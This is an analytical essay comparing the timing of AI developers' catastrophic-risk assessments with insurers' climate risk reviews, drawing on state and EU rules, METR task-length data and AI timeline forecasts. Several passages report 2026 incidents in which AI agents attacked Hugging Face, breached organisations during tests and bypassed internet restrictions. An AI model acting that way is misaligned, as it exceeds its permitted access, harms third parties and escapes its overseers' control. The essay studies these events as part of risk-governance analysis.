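Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Williams and Freund describe these summaries as quarterly reports, although a developer may propose another reasonable schedule, and consider their content broadly similar to that of Anthropic's Risk Reports.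 The law does not require a forecast or an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The European Union goes further on forecasts. Its rules for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory divides each serious risk into tiers and must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company must explain its assumptions, but it can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This flexibility largely answers the objection that nobody can name the exact month in which a model will cross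 a threshold.

Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They must use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The code lets each company define its own tiers, so a developer could make the next tier so demanding that it seemed far away. Companies send their estimates to the EU's AI Office but do not have to publish their full frameworks.

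The EU therefore expects these developers, but not insurers, to estimate when a danger will arise, even though insurers have to look much further ahead.

| Rules | Review interval | How far ahead | Forecast | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORSA, since 2016 | At least yearly, and after a significant change in risks | At least the planning period, usually 3–5 years; long-term climate scenarios from 2027 | Projection of capital needs; no probabilities for climate scenarios | Supervisor receives the results |
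| Anthropic, September 2023 | 3 months | A sixfold increase in effective compute | Implied by the buffer | – |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or 6 months of later improvements | No fixed distance | Informal estimates | External expert input |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 3–6 months, with extra updates for some new models | No fixed period; mainly present models | Not required; plans only | Full external review in limited cases; yearly check of procedures |
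| OpenAI, December 2023 | Each time effective compute more than doubles | No fixed period | Yes, of how risks will develop | – |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | Beyond the next round of tests, by an unstated buffer | Early-warning tests, without dates | – |
| California SB 53, January 2026 | 3 months for internal-use summaries, or another reasonable schedule; yearly for the framework | No fixed period | Not required | No audit required |
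| EU code of practice, August 2025 | Usually 6 months for the most capable models; 12 months for the framework | To the next risk tier, whenever that is | Yes, with a date range or probabilities | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

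## The case that AI assessments repeat the climate mismatch

AI developers mostly assess their existing models, so if a harm took ten years to build up, Anthropic could publish twenty or more Risk Reports in that time without including it. If so, AI developers have much the same problem as an insurer that looks five years ahead. This argument combines several sources, none of which applies Carney's phrase to developers' self-assessments. The 2017 study of analysts' forecasts did name AI as a risk that markets probably misprice, but it was about investors.

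### Small harms that add up

Most research on AI catastrophes concerns sudden events, such as an AI system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

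The paper illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. In it, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The problems also worsen one another. For example, when a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, so it watches them more closely and democratic institutions weaken. Kasirzadeh makes no claim about when such a collapse might happen.

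A hypothetical example shows why one company's assessment could miss the danger. Suppose society can absorb 100 units of strain before it becomes dangerously fragile. Twenty AI companies each add one unit a year, and society repairs 12 units a year, so strain grows by eight units a year and reaches the limit in 12.5 years. A company that assesses its own contribution over six months finds half a unit, and can honestly call that small. If it closed down, strain from the other nineteen would still reach the limit in just over 14 years. But if all twenty halved their contributions, they would add ten units a year, less than society repairs, and strain would never build up.

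Real-world strain has no standard unit of measurement, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the critical threshold. Other harms may arise only when AI systems interact. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, includes risks from unanticipated interactions among many AI systems. A developer would struggle to find these risks by testing only its own model.

Anthropic could include slow harms in its Risk Reports, because "fundamental destabilization of global systems" qualifies as a catastrophic risk under its policy. But its capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The company says it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It may therefore be studying slow harms outside the Risk Reports, but it doesn't have to count them when deciding whether a model's benefits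 justify its risks.

### How people might gradually lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe one slow harm in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work to function. The need for human work is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

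In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Businesses sell people coffee because people have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work instead, that money goes elsewhere, and businesses eventually shift their efforts away from pleasing human customers. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose out to firms that delegate more. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so machines replace workers sooner.

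A government funded by taxes on AI profits would likewise need its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their people. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse an order, but automated forces would remove that check.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, it protects people's incomes but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. The decline could be comfortable for a long time, with a growing economy, less crime and better public services. In the worst case, AI systems eventually outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

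All of this could happen while every AI system did what its user asked. A developer could correctly conclude that its model had followed instructions and sabotaged nothing, and still miss the harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures that no developer can observe by examining its own models, such as AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

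The protective measures would probably take years. Suppose a country needs ten years to redesign its taxes and institutions so that citizens keep their influence, and the harm occurs once people can no longer reverse the loss of that influence. Under the condition H ≥ L + R, an assessment made every six months that looks six months ahead guarantees timely warning only for measures that take no time. If the country had no other source of warning, its reforms would be nine and a half to ten years late. Monthly assessments would shorten the delay by at most five months.

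The argument's weakness is that it rests on reasoning and historical parallels rather than any measured loss of influence. It also requires AI to replace people in nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of both papers, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, economies will still need people. That objection doesn't apply to some of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, since mass surveillance and fake news don't require AI that can do everyone's job.

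### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download them and the company cannot delete the copies. Any assessment after the release therefore comes too late for a recall. An assessment before the release would have to consider every year in which somebody might use a copy, just as the coastal insurer has to consider the next 30 years before it makes a 30-year loan.

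Other people can also make a released model more capable by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Anthropic once required a new assessment of its own models after six months of such improvements. Nobody has a similar duty to reassess every modified copy of a released model.

Some of the danger from publishing a model's weights shrinks with time. As better models appear and defences improve, a five-year-old model may be of little use against well-protected computers. But a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon will still be able to do so years later. Publishing weights also lets outside researchers study the model, so the lasting risk is a reason to look further ahead before a release, not to forbid all releases.

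A developer that keeps its weights private has the same problem if someone steals them. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect the most capable models even from well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

### Costs to others and pressure from competitors

An ORSA covers losses that the insurer itself will suffer, whereas an AI developer mostly assesses harm to other people. The developer is therefore closer to Roe's example of a chemical company that can foresee the damage from its pollution and still find it profitable to continue. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, list the standard ways for a company to handle a risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it or terminate the activity that causes it. Transferring a risk means trying to make it someone else's problem, which they call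 "a nice option for corporations", though not for society.

One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, blamed "privatized profits but socialized harms" for pushing developers to rush ahead and underinvest in safety. The comment was anonymous and is not a finding of the study, but it describes the incentive well. If people permanently lose influence over their societies, most of those affected will have been born after the companies made their decisions. Carney said much the same about the costs of climate change.

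Competition makes it harder for any one company to hold back, and Anthropic says this is true of itself. It attributes the 2026 rewrite of its policy to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

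Any developer could use this reasoning to excuse almost anything, and Anthropic has set some limits on its own use of it. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, its Risk Report must compare its current and future models with those of competitors. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. This comparison is the closest the policy comes to assessing accumulated risk, but it is required only in those circumstances. Anthropic also promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

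A longer horizon would not remove the competitive pressure, but it might help companies and governments see a shared danger early enough to negotiate, since agreements take a long time to put in place. In the invented example, one company's restraint gained society less than two years, while an agreement among all twenty removed the danger. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) points out that the United States and China are competing too, and argues that governments cannot rely on AI companies' self-restraint. It proposes civil and criminal penalties for owners, managers and officials when AI causes damage. These would work best for harms that someone can trace to a particular company, which is difficult when hundreds of models have each contributed a little.

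### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, thinks speculative futures already get too much attention. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from present problems such as discrimination and election misinformation. Such talk also suits the companies, which can appear responsible by funding research into a catastrophe that does not threaten this year's profits. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) similarly describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

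The same could happen to a company's risk assessment. A developer might write fifty pages about risks in 2045 and two about the people its product harmed last month, even though it would be much easier to hold the company to account for those two pages.

But much of this criticism concerns sudden takeovers by superintelligent machines rather than slow harms. Loi and colleagues themselves complain that long-term thinkers neglect complicated chains of events, such as human rights violations eroding democracy until society can no longer cooperate against existential threats. This resembles what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative risk. Kasirzadeh also argues that the accumulative view can reconcile the two camps, because the social harms that worry AlgorithmWatch are the ones that build up. On that view, a company that measures discrimination carefully today is already doing part of its long-term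 assessment.

Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that worst-case scenarios hide more immediate risks, and that in most cases people could stop a hostile AI by cutting off its power. Cutting the power is no answer to gradual disempowerment, in which the economy would come to depend on the systems and few people would want to switch them off.

Sætra and Danaher see no need to choose between short-term and long-term risks. They recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation places each risk on a matrix according to its likelihood and impact. In their tentative example, bias is extremely likely but has a lower potential impact than human extinction, which is unlikely. The organisation then puts effort into each in proportion to the risk and makes sure its responses fit together. For example, a chemical company may face toxic spills now and the end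 of its whole way of doing business later, and its executives should deal with both.

They accept that attention may be scarce, but think the two sides could then argue about how to divide it. They doubt this would satisfy critics who see any supposedly objective ranking of risks as political. Loi and colleagues object more specifically that some long-term thinkers multiply a small probability by an almost unlimited number of future people, so present harms always rank lower. This is a good reason to reject that method of ranking, but a weaker reason to leave long-term harms out of a company's assessment, since the company can describe them without letting them override everything else. A matrix that lists each risk separately could still miss harms that matter only in combination.

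### What a long forecast could contain

A developer might look further ahead and still have nothing useful to say. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and doubt that anyone can predict such a transformation very far ahead. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. AlgorithmWatch says that expert estimates of AI risk are personal judgements about unprecedented events and shouldn't be mistaken for known odds, like those of a coin toss. In *Our house is on fire*, from a climate newsletter for Mint, Bhattacharya and Bera write that the odds quoted for an AI catastrophe have an unscientific mathematical basis, but that people should still take them seriously.

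AMICE made much the same complaint about climate projections beyond ten years, and it is stronger for AI. Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether its existing models have crossed a threshold, so its prediction of the labour market in 2045 would be worth very little.

Scenario analysis requires less foresight than forecasting. A developer could assume that in fifteen years AI does half of all office work, and ask which of its present decisions it would regret. It might wish it had not published certain weights, or had kept better records of how people used its models. If a decision looks bad in several quite different scenarios and is easy to change now, the company doesn't need to know which of them will happen. But the sceptics are right that the company learns little when each scenario calls for a different decision.

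Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a sensible rule for deciding which risks to examine, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them, and AlgorithmWatch's objection applies when people use it to decide that.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), society may be unable to correct harms of this kind by the time they become visible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions focus on whatever is most conspicuous and neglect their long-term capacity, and it recommends protected budgets for prevention. Neither protected budgets nor the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour depends on a precise forecast, but both take years to build, so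 someone has to decide on them before the need is obvious.

### Where the climate comparison fails

European supervisors could ask insurers for one scenario with warming below 2°C and another above it because climate models connect emissions to temperature. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, points out that climate scientists have thermometers, satellites, ice cores and decades of mature research, and that AI has no equivalent. The dispute over the NGFS's damage estimates was about how much warming would cost, and nobody involved doubted that further emissions would cause more warming.

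With AI, it is uncertain even whether a model does harm or good overall. The same model may help a government to watch its citizens and help those citizens to understand the law. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, but harms from different models have no common unit, and some of the effects may cancel out. AI's share of GDP could serve as a rough gauge, but it would measure how much an economy depends on AI, not whether people are worse off. There is also no historical record of a society that could do without human work.

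The periods are also shorter for AI than for climate. TIME notes that twenty years is short and that people regularly consider such timescales when discussing the climate. Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040 is 14 years away, less than half of EIOPA's "mid-term" range. To cover such slow harms, a developer might need to look fifteen or twenty years ahead, but not eighty.

Carney stressed that climate change also becomes harder to solve with each year of delay. Some AI harms work the same way, notably the release of weights and the loss of human skills, but a government can later repeal a bad law or dismantle a surveillance system. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this is possible only while people can still make their governments listen.

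## The case that AI risks arrive faster than assessments can respond

A harm that takes fifteen years to build up leaves plenty of time to prepare, if somebody looks that far ahead. Other AI harms might arrive within months of the first sign that they are possible. Looking further ahead helps little with these, because the developer has nothing specific to put in the later years of its assessment.

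### Nine months' warning

In a hypothetical example, a developer can first foresee a harm nine months before it happens. It reviews its risks every six months and needs twelve months to build protection. If a review falls on the day the harm becomes foreseeable, the developer starts work at once and finishes three months after the harm. If the last review was the day before, it starts almost six months later and finishes almost nine months after the harm. Planning fifty years ahead instead of five would not shorten either delay, because the harm would still be foreseeable only nine months in advance.

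For the insurer in the coastal town, the assessment horizon H determined how much warning it got. Here the threat itself does. If W is the time between the first moment anyone could foresee the harm and the harm itself, the firm's real warning is the smaller of H and W. Protection is certain to be ready in time only if

min(H, W) ≥ L + R,

where L is again the lead time and R the review interval. A developer chooses H and R, and it can often shorten L by spending more, but it has little control over W. In the table, W is always nine months.

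| Assessment horizon H | Review interval R | Lead time L | Protection ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 months | 12 months | 3–9 months late |
| 30 years | 6 months | 12 months | 3–9 months late |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6–12 months late |
| 5 years | 1 month | 12 months | 3–4 months late |
| 5 years | 6 months | 6 months | between 3 months early and 3 months late |
| 5 years | 3 months | 6 months | in time |

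More frequent reviews barely helped against a harm 30 years away, but here monthly reviews would cut the nine-month delay by up to five months. Even daily reviews would still leave the developer three months late, because the protection takes longer to build than the warning period lasts. The mismatch is reversed in this case, since the threat arrives before the developer can complete its next assessment and the protective measure.

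The example is weak because it assumes the developer does nothing until it can foresee the harm. An insurer holds capital against a bad year without knowing which storm will cause it, and a developer can improve its security before anyone has thought of the particular attack. The argument therefore applies mainly to protection that a company will not start, or cannot design, until it knows the threat. How often that happens depends largely on how quickly AI abilities grow and how long safeguards take.

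### How fast task length grows

The best-known measure of that growth comes from METR, the organisation that reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. For a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve has the form

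P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's task length. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and not how long the model can work unattended.

In January METR (2026) estimated the task length of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Task length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, also gives a doubling time of four months. Over any period, task length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in that period.

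| Doubling time | Growth between half-yearly reports | Growth in a year | Growth over a three-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.9× | 3.6× | about 48× |
| 131 days | 2.6× | 6.9× | about 330× |
| 4 months | 2.8× | 8× | 512× |
| 89 days | 4.1× | 17× | about 5,000× |

The climate, by comparison, warms by roughly 0.2°C a decade, or 0.06°C over a three-year plan. Degrees are hard to compare with multiples, but the expected flood loss in the invented coastal town rises by about 23% in three years, even on the faster path. An insurer can raise its premiums by 23%, but an AI developer with a three-year plan would have to prepare for models that can do tasks hundreds of times longer than the models it is testing now can do.

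The figure of 512 is only a rough guide. Multiplying a 16-hour task by 512 gives about four years of full-time work, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its current set contains too few tasks that the best models fail. In January the set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. Its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At one doubling every four months, going from the low end to the high end would take more than eight months, which is nearly all of the warning time in the example.

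METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is growing is more reliable than its estimate of the length itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested. It also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

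Making tasks ten times longer does not always make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 probably came from crossing this easy range, which current models passed some time ago.

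A steady trend also weakens the case for a reversed mismatch in one respect, because it makes progress predictable. If task length doubles every four months, a developer can work out well over a year in advance roughly when its models will manage week-long tasks. But it cannot predict from the trend which dangerous abilities will come with those tasks. A company may predict the task length of next summer's model fairly accurately and still not know whether the model will be able to break out of its test environment. The warning W depends on predicting such abilities, for which there is no comparable trend.

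### Faster progress at Anthropic

In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could automate it fully. Six months later, METR reported that such an acceleration was under way.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to unreleased models' test results. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training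 compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

If abilities grow twice as fast, nine months' worth of progress takes four and a half. With the same safeguards and half-yearly reviews, protection in the example arrives 7½ to 13½ months late. AI might also halve the time needed to build the safeguards, which would cut the delay to 1½ to 7½ months, slightly less than at the original pace of growth. Some safeguards, such as automated tests of a model's filters, would speed up in this way, but those that depend on legislators, construction firms or human volunteers would take about as long as they do now.

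The public cannot check most of the evidence for the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a fair reason, but readers have to trust METR more than they should need to. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on their cooperation, and that one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

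METR acknowledged that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

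In the public version of its Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling is roughly where its policy sets the capability threshold for automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it considered a factor above two plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

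METR published that judgement on 5 November, 113 days after the date to which the Risk Report applied. By then Anthropic had finished training two further models, one in August or September and the other in September or October. The estimates had also risen within six weeks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for one model to about 1.7 for the next, and then to METR's 1.9. The last increase came from including newer unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described this as her own reading, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

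Mother Jones reports, however, that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. The acceleration may therefore be specific to Anthropic or to how Anthropic measures it, and a developer would be unwise to assume that its own warning time has halved.

### Events between assessments

OpenAI's classifications of its own models also suggest how quickly AI risks can arrive. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). About seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in that field (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If OpenAI had started a twelve-month safeguard on the day of the first classification, it would have had about five months left when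 it announced the second.

Both dates record a company's judgement rather than a harm. A precautionary classification may come well before a model has the ability, so the true interval could be shorter than seven months. It could also be longer if OpenAI became more cautious in between. Still, if the company had reviewed its framework only once a year, it could have missed the whole step from one level to the next.

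The incidents of 2026 unfolded even faster. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Featured Research* dates its investigation to 26 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI had another incident on 20 September and had reported it by 25 September.

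The Hugging Face attack was over in three days, and Anthropic's breaches began and came to light between its February and August Risk Reports. No practical schedule of assessments would have caught the attack while it was happening; that requires continuous monitoring. But researchers had worried for years about AI systems escaping from their test environments, so these events may have been foreseeable, and preparation may have started too late.

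In biology, the assessment itself was too slow. The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported took place in mid-2025, but the researchers did not publish it until February 2026, when better models were already available. In METR's January figures, the task length was 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had measured by December. Task length in software is weak evidence about ability in laboratory biology, but it gives some idea of how much the models had improved. Cells grow and people learn laboratory techniques no faster than before, so later trials will probably have the same problem.

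In this case the evidence came late, but protection was already in place. Anthropic had switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer be sure that its models fell short of the relevant threshold. Acting on doubt instead of waiting for proof is the best practical answer to the reversed mismatch, and it works as long as the safeguard exists or the company can build it quickly.

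Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which the highest level of security, protection against the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. It is therefore unknown how long this protection would take to develop, so waiting for a clear threat before starting would be reckless.

The move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that should withstand quantum computers, may be another example. US government agencies and eight large companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have urged that it happen quickly. In *AI #197*, thezvi linked the appeal to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity but was waiting for the situation to become clearer. Large organisations need years to replace their encryption. If AI has brought forward their deadline, this would be a reversed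 mismatch on a very large scale, but the public evidence does not yet establish that it has.

### How far task length is from harm

A model that can do longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that AI did worse on messier work. A two-hour task is roughly what a newly hired freelancer, rather than an expert who knows the project, could do in two hours. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are also getting harder to measure. One new task was to design evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

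Naam compared the trend with data on real work inside AI companies. He found that AI could do tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI's performance on real work would trail its performance on tests by roughly 20 months. A developer that saw an ability in tests 20 months before it worked in practice would have enough warning for the twelve-month safeguard and the six-month review interval, which total 18 months.

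Naam thinks the gap is widening as well, because the 80% figure at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. But OpenAI's results look different at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* reports that the estimated success of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Because the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time must have more than doubled in seven months.

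The success rate that matters depends on the harm. A company that wants to hand its research over to an AI needs one that is right nearly every time, and OpenAI says humans remain central to its work. An attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success and failure carries no penalty, five independent attempts will succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Slow progress at the 80% success rate is therefore more reassuring about the automation of research than about cyberattacks. The July attack took place while AI agents still failed at most of OpenAI's longer research tasks.

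### Pausing

Developers can also stop, a protective measure that takes very little time to put in place. On 18 August, 29 days after tracing the July attack to its own agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models within five days of the September incident, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

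In the example, a measure that takes two weeks is ready 2½ to 8½ months before the harm, even with half-yearly reviews. But a pause only gives the developer time to develop the safeguard it lacks. To close the gap completely, the pause would have to last three to nine months, until the twelve-month project was finished. The August pauses lasted weeks. By early December thezvi described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of its work within about ten weeks of the September announcement.

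A company's pause also does nothing about harm from other companies' models. In September, while METR was still examining Anthropic's acceleration, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. An industry-wide agreement would also take time to arrange, and nobody knows how long.

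Finally, a company has to notice the danger before it can pause. The summer's pauses came after agents had already broken into other organisations' systems. If a developer needs a week to discover a three-day attack and another four weeks to announce a pause, the pause comes too late to prevent that attack, though it can prevent the next one.

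## When AI harms might come and what assessment period would fit

Whether an AI developer looks far enough ahead depends on when dangerous abilities will arrive and how long it takes to prepare for them. Forecasters disagree by decades about when the most capable systems will arrive. Companies have published little about how long preparation takes, but there is enough evidence for rough estimates.

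### Forecasts made in 2026

The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records of prediction). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, because the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

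Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 25%. Without it, the chance is about 20%, and the date by which AGI is as likely as not moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of different people.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone that could come much sooner. It calls a system an automated coder if an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that task length was doubling faster than they had thought.

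In August the AI Futures Project added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Let u be the speed-up today and U the speed-up that would mark an automated coder. If the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. The date is not very sensitive to today's speed-up, u. Lowering u to 1.04, his rough lower bound, moves the date only to spring 2030. A doubling time, d, of ten months instead of five would have about the same effect.

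Two other methods, based on task length and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Their August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Because two leading developers paused some of their work in 2026, the real dates should be somewhat later.

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, forecasters estimate when someone will devise, test and publicly announce an AI system that meets the site's criteria. On 26 October 2026, the median date was September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a "general" one. Forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that the general system would arrive before late March 2028, and the same chance that it would arrive after October 2036. Announcing a system is easier than selling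 it at a tolerable price, which may explain part of the 20-year gap between the Metaculus forecast and the expert panel's.

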